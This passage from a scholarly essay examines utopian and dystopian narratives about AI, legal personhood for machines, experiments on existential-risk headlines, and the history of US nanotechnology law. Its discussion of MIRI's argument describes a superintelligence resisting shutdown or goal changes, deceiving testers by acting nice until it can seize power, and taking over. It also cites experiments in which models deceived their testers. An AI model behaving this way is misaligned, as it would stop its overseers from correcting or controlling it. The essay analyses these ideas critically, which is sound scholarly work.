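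Torres also argues that advocates of handover have barely considered how a world run by humans would become one run by AI when almost nobody wants this, and that the attempt might provoke a war. Torres offers no survey to show that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people would refuse, but the burden of proof surely lies with the advocates. A small group that proposes to end self-government for everybody should have to show that everybody has agreed, rather than rely on a belief that people will agree later.

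### Whether an AI can be a legal person

Coexistence would need rules about what a machine may own, promise and answer for. Lawyers ask whether an AI can be a legal person, meaning something that holds rights and duties in its own name. Chesterman (2026) points out in *From Slaves to Synths?* that companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand are legal persons. He separates two grounds for granting the status, which are that it may be useful to everyone else or that the thing may deserve it.

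In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status under which the most advanced robots would be "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. The worry was practical, that a machine that learns might injure someone even though no human was at fault.

Chesterman thinks legal personhood would make the problem worse. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Compulsory insurance, which the Parliament also suggested, would provide money for the claim, but the law can require an owner or manufacturer to buy insurance without making the car a legal person.

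The Commission never took up the proposal. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against it, and in 2019 an expert group that advised the Commission concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality. The Parliament reversed its position in October 2020, when it declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. The EU instead extended the liability of manufacturers. A 2024 directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

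Whether a machine might deserve personhood is a separate question. New York courts refused to free the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko because, the courts reasoned, rights come with duties that chimpanzees can't bear. Critics replied that babies can't bear duties either. Chesterman would deny personhood to today's AI because it shows no evidence of consciousness, but would reconsider if that changed. He also states flatly that machines do not suffer, which he can't know, since he grants that we don't understand consciousness even in ourselves.

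Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies it to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota wrote a similar exclusion into its definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. An Ohio bill of 2025 went further and would have declared AI systems non-sentient, forbidden anyone to marry one, and held owners and developers responsible for harm the systems cause.

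A critical posthumanist would notice that Idaho's legislators denied legal personhood to rivers, animals and machines in a single sentence but left that of corporations intact. The laws make sense as a way to stop manufacturers from shifting liability onto their products. They are premature as a judgment about what machines deserve, because unless repealed they would apply however strong the evidence of machine consciousness became.

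They may also be easier to get around than they look. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some American company statutes let a person set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow an AI's decisions, and then withdraw. Other lawyers dispute that the statutes allow this. If Bayern is right, the AI could in effect own property and sign contracts without being a legal person, because the company would be one.

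## How utopian and dystopian accounts of AI are built, and what they do to readers

The American legislators who denied legal personhood to machines were thinking partly of machines that nobody has built. Most people learn about such machines from essays, manifestos or headlines, and how these are constructed affects what readers think is sensible to do.

The term "sociotechnical imaginary", which Dunér applies to transhumanism, comes from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study the politics of science. They define these imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". The visions depend on advances in science and technology and also help to justify them. Jasanoff and Kim's first example, in 2009, was nuclear power. American officials presented themselves as containing a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials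 presented it as a way to develop the nation. Each vision combined a forecast with a view of what the state was for.

The definition is hard to meet. A chief executive's essay is plainly a public performance, but showing that anyone else has adopted its vision requires further evidence.

### How Altman and Amodei describe a good future

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two such essays. Sam Altman of OpenAI published *The Intelligence Age* on his website on 23 September 2024, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* that October. Altman's essay is about a thousand words long, and Amodei's is at least ten times that length. Altman thinks it "possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days", a line Fortune highlighted in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024).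 Three thousand days from the essay's publication would be December 2032. Amodei expects powerful AI to cure most infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers and double the human lifespan. He also hopes for a lasting victory of liberal democracy, which he calls "eternal 1991".

Barkett finds four rhetorical operations in both essays. In *self-exemption*, an author distances himself from hype and then engages in it. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then makes the predictions above. Barkett does not accuse him of bad faith. He separates self-exemption from ordinary hedging by asking whether the disclaimer changes what follows, and he thinks Amodei's does not. His evidence for Altman is much weaker. It is a passage in which Altman admits that the story will not be entirely positive, which concedes risk but does not distance him from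 hype.

*Inevitability* makes a series of decisions look like the course of history. Altman sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked". This leaves out the people who chose to fund the research and build the data centres, so a reader may not notice that they could have chosen otherwise. Amodei writes that humanity "was already headed" towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could get it there sooner. But he qualifies this with "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and Barkett quotes the qualification without giving it any weight. Altman, too, warns that if people build too little computing infrastructure, they will fight wars over AI and the rich will get most of the use of it. Both men treat the arrival of the technology as settled but are much less sure who will benefit.

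In an *absorbed concession*, the author admits a problem and dismisses it almost at once. On lost jobs, Altman writes "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and observes that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable. Prosperity in the distant future is little comfort to people who need work now. Barkett's reading fits Altman, but people who share I.J. Good's expectation of an intelligence explosion would find Amodei rather cautious. Amodei lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve, including the slowness of physical experiments, missing data and the laws of physics. He then predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, roughly a tenfold acceleration. Barkett quotes him as open to a thousand years of progress in the same period, but omits the end of the sentence, where Amodei doubts that a hundred years of progress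 could happen in one year, so his concession does limit his forecast. Amodei also published a second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, about the risks in January 2026. Axios reported his worry that governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate what could go wrong.

Barkett uses the term *implied indispensability* for the way a company can become essential to a story that hardly mentions it. Neither author discusses competitors, investors or revenue, and Anthropic appears only twice in Amodei's essay. Barkett argues that a company doesn't need to advertise itself if its leader describes a future that only such companies could deliver. Ambiguous wording adds to the effect, as when Amodei writes near the end that "we have the opportunity to play some small role", where "we" could mean humanity or his own staff. This is a sharp observation, but it is hard to see what could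 count against it, because Barkett treats Amodei's near-silence about Anthropic as evidence and could have called frequent praise self-promotion.

Altman and Amodei are rivals with different temperaments, yet they write in the same way, so Barkett infers that the form comes at least partly from the position their companies occupy. But Kurzweil was already presenting progress as a curve that wars and depressions could not bend in 2005, when he had no leading AI company to run. Altman and Amodei may simply have inherited the form. Barkett has no evidence of how readers responded, and he describes the essays only as attempts to establish an imaginary. I think they are more accurately called "vanguard visions", a term he borrows from the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner for futures that a small leading group promotes.

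### How MIRI describes a bad one

*The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a dystopian counterpart to these essays. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. It published the text on its own site in February 2025 and on the web forum LessWrong that August. The argument has five steps.

1. *AI will not stop at the human level.* Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, developers can always add chips, and AI can help to improve AI. At the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

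2. *A superintelligence will pursue goals.* To finish a long and difficult task, a system has to keep finding ways round obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish does without wanting anything in the human sense. People who try to switch the system off, or to change its goal, are obstacles too.

3. *The goals will probably be wrong.* Developers shape a neural network by rewarding what it does, and they have no way to install a goal or check that it is there. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, and the result was people who like junk food.

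4. *Wrong goals would be fatal.* More resources and fewer rivals help with almost any goal. The machine would not have to hate us, any more than builders hate the crabgrass on a construction site.

5. *Governments can still prevent this.* They should create an "off switch", which means tracking the chips, confining advanced work to monitored sites, and agreeing in advance who can order a shutdown.

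MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not act aggressively and soon. If the first four steps were independent, each would need a probability of about 97% to produce that figure. The researchers could answer that the steps support one another, but they show no calculation. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who has put the risk at 10% over twenty years and, on another occasion, at more than half. Even the lower figure would justify drastic precautions, but it would not support MIRI's claim that extinction is the default outcome.

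Much of the argument depends on the third step's claim that people must succeed on the "first critical try" because a failed attempt would kill them. A LessWrong commenter on *The problem* thought that three years of working with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover look about a third as likely, since researchers would have real systems to study and correct. So far, the pace of progress has been somewhere between this scenario and what happened in Go. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of research taste, the leading models took about three and a half years to go from far below the best human experts' efficiency to well above it, which is slower than in Go but not by enough to be reassuring.

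Barkett's list fits this text only in part. MIRI's researchers do absorb a concession into their argument: they admit that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, but say this is no reason for optimism because most of the goals it might have would be bad for us. On indispensability, they say the opposite of what Barkett hears in Altman and Amodei. They argue that it makes no difference whether the "right" people build the machine, since everyone dies either way. Yet they also write that too few experts can tell a safe proposal from a lethal one, and a reader will naturally assume that they count themselves among the few.

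### Three manifestos compared

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares MIRI's text with two others on four dimensions. One is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The other is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 to study AI outside the large companies.

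| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Extinction, unless governments halt superintelligence | Abundance without limit, perhaps beyond Earth | Technology that serves marginalised communities, who may refuse it |
| Social order | AI companies gain power briefly, then everyone loses | Entrepreneurs create progress; regulators and critics obstruct it | Communities share in the design of research and receive pay for it |
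| Science and technology | Work that machines could take over from people | The answer to every material problem | A political activity that should follow community needs |
| Who can change course | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Grassroots movements |

Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", and he treats people who ask for caution as enemies of progress. DAIR's researchers think a research project can rightly end in a decision not to build something. It is hard to imagine a policy that both would support, and neither would welcome the worldwide ban MIRI proposes.

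Oldenburg and Papyshev nevertheless conclude that all three are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt that camp's remedy. They call this "critical juncture logic". The charge is too broad, since anyone who calls for action has to say what will happen without it. A doctor who tells a patient that untreated appendicitis could kill her is not a fatalist. Andreessen comes closest to deserving the label, because he recognises no route to prosperity except markets and technology. DAIR deserves it least, because its researchers reject inevitability outright. Their document is mostly about how to treat research participants, so Oldenburg and Papyshev have to infer the determinism from DAIR's criticisms.

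Oldenburg and Papyshev also chose only one text for each camp. MIRI is among the most pessimistic organisations working on extinction risk, and many people who take the risk seriously, including Amodei, think companies can build very powerful AI safely. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence about the three movements, though it is good evidence about the documents themselves. Oldenburg and Papyshev go on to find deterministic assumptions in several governments' AI policies, but they say they do not know how these assumptions reached the officials.

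### One break in history, and a few people at the controls

Amodei's utopian account and MIRI's dystopian one both divide history in two. Amodei expects a century of progress in biology within a decade, and MIRI's researchers think humanity gets only one attempt. Altman's Intelligence Age also marks a divide, but a less sharp one, because he presents it as the latest in a series of ages. Andreessen fits the pattern less well because he expects steady, incremental progress.

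Utopian and dystopian accounts also leave control of AI to very few people. Altman and Amodei have AI companies in mind, while MIRI's researchers look to governments and a handful of experts. Everyone else can only wait for the outcome, whether wealth or death. Barkett points out that Amodei imagines sub-Saharan Africa reaching China's present income per head within a decade, but that his essay mentions Africans only as people AI will help. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* takes this criticism further and also applies it to critics of doomsday talk.

 

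*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the choice between utopia and dystopia does not capture what AI may do in the global South, and neither does the usual list of immediate harms. It gives the example of Kenya, where misinformation campaigns were disrupting politics before chatbots were available to write them.

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that utopian and dystopian stories both hide the people who make the decisions. He writes that jobs disappear because managers decide that cutting them would be profitable, not because AI takes them. This point still holds, though other parts of his article have aged badly, such as his view that language models can only imitate the form of their training texts. It is a stronger criticism of Altman's "deep learning worked" than of MIRI,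 whose researchers blame the companies directly and ask governments to stop them.

A reader who believes AI will change society in a single break may also undervalue ordinary measures. Accident reporting, liability insurance and retraining are useful if AI changes society over thirty years, but they look pointless to someone who expects paradise or extinction by 2032.

### The comparison with the end times

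Religious stories also feature a sudden end to history, a few people who saw it coming, and salvation or destruction for the rest. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci traced the resemblance between ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses and the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil, including the promise of new and better bodies. Latzer, in *Digitalization, AI and the rise of techno-religion*, regards transhumanist ideas about AI as an actual religion. He names Kurzweil, Bostrom and Musk as its prophets, and finds believers and doctrines but no official church. Unlike Christianity, which promises salvation after death, this religion promises it in the present life through technology. *Big bang, low bar* cites a 2023 Washington Post article in which critics made the same charge against the pessimists, saying that claims about existential risk "sound closer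 to a religion than research".

Latzer's case depends on a definition of religion so broad that football clubs would meet much of it. He counts something as religious if it does what religions do, such as helping people find meaning, cope with uncertainty and hold together as a group, even if they don't know they are practising a religion. He may well be right about the place transhumanism has in some people's lives, but its forecasts could still be correct, whether they comfort or terrify those who believe them.

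The form of a belief is weak evidence of whether it is true, as two past predictions show. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, but he did not. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard became convinced that a nuclear chain reaction could release enough energy to destroy cities. He had read about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells, and he urged a small circle of colleagues to keep their results secret. Other physicists could test the mechanism he proposed, and their experiments showed that it worked, even though an outsider might have taken his warning for another private revelation about the end of the world.

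The resemblance to religion is a good reason to give less weight to people's conviction. If many of us would like to live at the decisive moment in history, we will believe that we do on rather little evidence, so the number of sincere believers is weaker evidence than it seems. The resemblance has no bearing on whether Good's mechanism or MIRI's five steps are correct. One important difference is that the Millerites looked forward to the end, while MIRI's researchers are asking governments to prevent it.

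Whether believers let evidence count against them is a more useful question, and MIRI has difficulty with it. Its researchers argue that no amount of good behaviour in tests would show an AI to be friendly, because a hostile one would "lay low and act nice" until it could seize power. They also cite experiments in which models deceived their testers as a warning. But if deception in a test is evidence of danger, honesty in the same test must be at least slight evidence of safety, which follows from a rule about evidence that Yudkowsky himself explained in 2007. The researchers can reasonably reply that honesty is very weak evidence when a machine is clever enough to recognise a test, but that is a claim about how informative the tests are, and people can investigate it.

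### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Other critics object to the dystopian story because they think it distracts people from present problems. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, later said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policy-makers from problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

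*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Across the three studies, participants were asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

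Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction hypothesis is about how such headlines affect people's ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the earlier study | Change in the June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
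| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Size of the impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, about three would pass the usual statistical test by chance. After they correct for this, only the rise of 0.18 remains statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction from distraction. The fall of 0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly misses the threshold. It did not recur in the larger June study, but that study had no British participants, so the British half of the May sample may still have produced the fall.

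People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The results support this claim rather than the slightly stronger one in the article's title.

The experiments are also limited by their rating scale, which lets participants give both kinds of risk eight out of ten without choosing between them. A larger sample would not fix this. Distraction matters where risks compete for limited attention, as on a front page or in a regulator's budget. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, which comes closer to a forced choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. They also measured opinions right after participants read a few headlines, and years of such headlines might have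 a different effect. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open whether stories of extinction affect the public agenda, research funding, the supply of experts or the attention of regulators.

If those stories distract anyone, it is probably not the general public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. Yet in 2023 the threat of extinction was being discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street, and that November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Such stories can influence a prime minister even if they persuade few voters, so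 surveys of ordinary readers may have studied the wrong audience.

People who build AI are another small audience. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that whether to slow AI down or speed it up had become one of the main disputes through which people make sense of the technology. They warn that a nuanced position is difficult to promote when people fall back on a familiar frame. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan face this problem because they expect AI to transform society but think the transformation will take a long time.

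Officials hear both dramatic and modest stories about AI. *WHO and artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of the World Health Organization, divides these into "strong" narratives, which range from human-like machines to the singularity, and "weak" ones about particular applications.

 

*WHO and artificial intelligence* cites critics who say the strong kind draws attention away from current harms, which is the *Nature* editors' complaint applied to institutions. To settle this, researchers would have to look beyond headlines and rating scales and find out how many people a regulator moved from discrimination cases to work on the most advanced models after 2023, and whether the money for that work would otherwise have gone to discrimination cases.

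## Nanotechnology from 2000 to 2010: an early case of visions entering law

In 2003 the US Congress wrote superhuman AI into a law about nanotechnology. Records of the hearings, votes and budgets survive, so anyone can trace the idea from a popular book to the law, and enough time has passed to see what officials did with it.

Nanotechnology means working with matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where a material can behave quite differently than it does in larger pieces. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of ten hydrogen atoms in a row.

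### Assemblers, grey goo and Bill Joy

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, made nanotechnology famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986). He described molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would hold reactive molecules in position and bond them into almost any stable structure. Assemblers could in principle build a rocket engine out of cheap carbon or repair a frozen brain one cell at a time, so the book appealed strongly to Extropians and to people who had signed up for cryonics.

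One assembler would be useless, because even an ounce of material contains more atoms than it could place, so assemblers would have to build more assemblers. Drexler imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion of them, and within two days, if they found enough raw material, they would outweigh the Earth. He called the result of such an accident "grey goo".

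Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a much larger audience with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He pointed out that an atomic bomb takes rare materials and a large industrial effort, whereas a self-copying machine or microbe might take only knowledge, and would then spread by itself. He wanted scientists to relinquish the most dangerous lines of research, much as the United States had given up biological weapons. Joy had started worrying after a conversation in 1998 with Ray Kurzweil, whose forecast he largely accepted but found horrifying.

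### Could anyone build an assembler?

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, thought assemblers were impossible. He was also a leading advocate of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme that President Clinton had proposed in January 2000. Public fear of grey goo could have damaged the programme.

In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky. To control a chemical reaction, a machine has to control every atom near the reaction site, and fingers made of atoms would not fit there. An atom that bonded to a finger firmly enough to be carried would also be hard to release.

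Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the structures in living cells that build proteins, work without them. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between the two men on 1 December 2003. Smalley accepted the example of enzymes but replied that they work in water, where nobody could make steel or a silicon chip. Drexler said he had in mind something more like a dry factory, with conveyor belts and mechanical arms. Smalley did not believe that molecules would react as intended just because a machine pushed them together, and he accused Drexler of frightening children.

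The ribosome is a serious problem for Smalley's argument because it is a molecular machine that builds complicated things by following instructions. But it makes only proteins, and Drexler needed a machine that could make nearly anything. Neither man had an experiment that settled the matter. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators, and Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

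### Two reports on converging technologies

Officials set out their own vision in *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), which grew out of a government workshop. It was edited by Mihail Roco, an engineer who led the coordination of the Initiative, and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist at the National Science Foundation. They expected nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science to merge, because researchers in all four fields would soon be able to work on matter at the same tiny scale. They thought that within ten or twenty years people might have fast direct connections between their brains and machines, and bodies that resisted ageing. They wanted the government to make improving human performance a national research priority.

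Roco and Bainbridge's view is close to transhumanism, but they made enhancement a goal for the state to pursue, whereas Sandberg's morphological freedom obliges the state only to leave people alone.

The European Commission asked an expert group for its view, and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann wrote the group's report, *Converging Technologies – Shaping the Future of European Societies* (2004). The group also expected the fields to converge, but it wanted governments to choose a social problem first, such as obesity, and then ask which sciences, including the social sciences, could help with it. It preferred engineering "for the mind", such as a tool that helps people find information, to engineering "of the mind", such as an implant that alters a healthy brain.

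The European approach gives the public more say in what research is for. Its weakness is that nobody knows in advance which research will solve which problem. For example, a study of lizard venom contributed to the development of today's weight-loss drugs, but a committee on obesity would have been unlikely to fund it.

Neither report became a funding programme under its own name. However, Representative Alcee Hastings used the American phrase "improving human performance" in Congress, listing it among the promises of nanotechnology in a debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003).

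### How superhuman AI got into the act

The bill under debate was meant to give the Initiative a basis in law. Four witnesses had discussed nanotechnology's effects on society at a hearing on 9 April 2003 (transcript in House Committee on Science, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). Before the hearing, committee staff gave members a summary of Joy's essay and of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's new novel about swarms of predatory nanorobots, and noted that many experts thought Joy's warnings belonged in science fiction.

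In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) applied his law of accelerating returns to the size of technology. He calculated that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension, so most of it would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. By then, he testified, people would be able to make almost any product for pennies per pound and keep their bodies and brains healthy indefinitely.

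Kurzweil opposed Joy's proposal because he thought a ban would drive research underground and would take a totalitarian state to enforce. He took some comfort from computer viruses, which also copy themselves but had remained only a nuisance because of the work of an unregulated industry. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, objected that computer viruses stay inside computers, while nanomaterials would enter our bodies and the environment. Winner also shared the Europeans' complaint about priorities, telling members that in nanotechnology "the tools go out looking opportunistically for things to do".

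Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a centre at Rice on the environmental effects of nanotechnology, wanted the money to go to research on what tiny particles did in the body. They were already in cosmetics, but hardly anyone had studied their effects. Kurzweil thought existing safety rules could deal with the particles. Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, which she had co-founded to prepare for Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, agreed with Colvin that this research needed more funding, but she also wanted unbiased physicists to judge whether molecular manufacturing was feasible.

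Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, asked each witness how many years it would take to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Kurzweil said 26 and Colvin said 45. Winner said "I hope never" and asked why public money should be spent on creating "post-humans". Peterson said 25 to 30 and added that she was surprised anyone had asked.

Three weeks later the committee adopted Sherman's amendment to include "nonhuman intelligence" in the research on social and ethical concerns, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003). It rejected his proposal to reserve 5% of the research budget for such work. The full House passed the bill 405 to 19. Members first rejected an amendment that would have required research on toxicity, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003).

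George W. Bush signed the act on 3 December 2003, two days after the exchange between Drexler and Smalley appeared. Its text is in the United States Code as *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018). The tenth of the eleven activities it lists is to ensure that officials consider "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns". The two concerns it names are that nanotechnology might be used for "enhancing human intelligence" and that it might help to build "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

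Few visions can be traced so clearly into a law. But Sherman already knew Kurzweil's forecast and cited it before asking his question, so Kurzweil's testimony was probably not what converted him. The vision also does not explain the roughly $3.7 billion that the act authorised over four years, since the act's supporters in the House talked mostly about jobs, foreign competition and a forecast that the market would reach $1 trillion by 2015. The Environmental Protection Agency's share of this money was less than 1%.

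The forecasts also sounded firmer when they were repeated later. In *Engineered Intelligence*, Sherman (2007) told a technology conference that the "consensus of experts" at the hearing was roughly 25 years, although only two of the four experts had given a similar estimate.

### What officials did with the clause

Congress also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to carry out two one-time studies. One was to cover responsible development, and the council's *Statement of Task* repeats the act's list of subjects, including self-replicating machines, the enhancement of human intelligence, and AI.

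The committee published its findings in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its chapter on responsible development is almost entirely about health, safety and the environment. The members wrote that ethical and social issues "were not a central issue" for them, and they did not discuss superhuman AI. Like Colvin, they recommended more research on the effects of nanomaterials.

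The other study was about feasibility, but Congress asked about molecular self-assembly instead of Peterson's question. In self-assembly, molecules fall into a pattern without anyone placing them, as water does when it freezes. This was plainly feasible, since manufacturers already relied on it. The committee chose to look at Drexler's proposals as well. The National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient the manufacturing systems he proposed might become, and that funding should go to researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The members compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which was later achieved, and to studies of "space elevators", which nobody has built.

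The act also called for an American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center to study social and ethical implications. The closest equivalent was a pair of Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, which the National Science Foundation funded from 2005. Over five years, Arizona State University received about $6 million for its center and the University of California, Santa Barbara, about $5 million. At a workshop in 2005, the director of the Initiative's coordinating office reported that agencies had set aside $38.5 million for safety research and $42.6 million for ethical and legal questions and public communication. The National Research Council puts the combined share at 8% of federal nanotechnology funds. Sherman had lost the vote on 5%, but the agencies spent about that much, though the $42.6 million also covered education.

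Some of the money went to research on human enhancement. The Arizona centre made it a research theme, and in 2008 helped to run a National Citizens' Technology Forum, where 74 people in six places discussed it. They were much keener on treating illness than on improving the healthy. The act had recommended this kind of citizens' panel, so officials and researchers did follow up on its words about human intelligence.

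The act's words about AI seem to have had no comparable effect. When Congress amended the act in January 2017, it changed the outside reviews from every three years to every four. Its only change to the sentence that had ordered the study of AI was to replace "triennial" with "quadrennial".

### What nanotechnology became

Neither grey goo nor an assembler has appeared. By 2015 the federal government had spent about $20.9 billion on nanotechnology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, and most products on the market were modest improvements such as faster processors, stain-resistant clothes and clear sunscreen. Clinton had talked in 2000 of storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and fifteen years later this was still listed among nanotechnology's possible future uses.

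The commercial forecast was more accurate than the visionary ones. One consulting firm estimated that products containing nanotechnology brought in $731 billion in 2012, though this figure counts the full value of the products, not just the nanotechnology in them. Nanotechnology also eventually had a major success in medicine, when the makers of the leading Covid-19 vaccines packed fragile genetic material into nanoparticles of fat.

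Computer chips are the most favourable test of Kurzweil's predicted rate of shrinkage. The transistors on an advanced chip were about 260 nanometres apart in 2004 and about 50 two decades later, so the reduction he predicted for one decade took about two. Chips count as nanotechnology under the usual definition, as Kurzweil pointed out in 2003, but most cars, houses and furniture do not, and few products cost pennies per pound.

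The particles Colvin had discussed became the problem that regulators had to solve. In two studies from 2004, researchers put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats and found toxic effects unlike those of ordinary soot. In 2008 another team found that long nanotubes could damage the lining of a mouse's abdomen much as asbestos does.

American law was badly suited to nanomaterials. Its rules on new chemicals depended on a substance's molecular identity, but two particles with the same composition can behave differently because of their size. Colvin told the 2005 workshop that buyers of carbon-60, Smalley's football-shaped molecule, received a safety sheet that referred to other forms of carbon as "nuisance dust". The Food and Drug Administration had little power over cosmetics, and might not know that a product contained nanomaterials unless the maker mentioned it.

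In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would generally treat carbon nanotubes as new chemicals, and in 2010 it restricted the uses of some of them. The European Union passed a law in 2009 that required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials. Kurzweil had therefore been wrong when he said at the hearing that the existing rules were enough.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

Nordmann drew a general lesson from these debates in "If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics" (2007). He noticed that ethicists often begin with a guess, such as "if implants could make us vastly more intelligent", and continue with a demand, such as "then we must decide now who should have them". The "if" is then forgotten, and people argue about an improbable future as though it were on its way. Nordmann thought that people have limited ethical attention, and that those who devote it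 to such futures neglect present technology.

In 2003 the House voted to keep a clause about superhuman machines and refused to require research on toxic particles, which fits his complaint. But the clause cost nothing, and the budgets do not show that work on remote questions took money from toxicology. The campaign group Environmental Defense wanted $100 million a year for safety research, more than twice what the government planned to spend. The Arizona centre, which studied enhancement among many other topics, cost little more than $1 million a year. More than nine-tenths of the Initiative's money went to neither safety nor ethics, so if toxicology lost money to anything, it was to ordinary research and development.

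Fear of grey goo, a hypothetical mass of self-replicating nanomachines that consumes the biosphere, may have helped draw regulators' attention to nanoparticles. In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, a phrase he later denied using. That June the government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Their experts dismissed that scenario but recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances.

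The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that an unlikely event may deserve attention if the stakes are high enough. Sherman told the House that superhuman intelligence would not arise that decade, but that working out how to deal with it would take more than a decade. In his 2007 speech he added that the benefits of computing would come gradually and long before the dangers, so people would be tempted to put off thinking about the dangers.

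Sherman's clause now looks much less remote. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, an AI model chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts, and Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks an AI will probably train its own successor by the end of 2028. These models run on chips with nanoscale parts, and he explicitly counted computer engineering as "dry nanotechnology". Nanotechnology is therefore helping to develop AI that exceeds human capacity in some kinds of work, much as the act describes.

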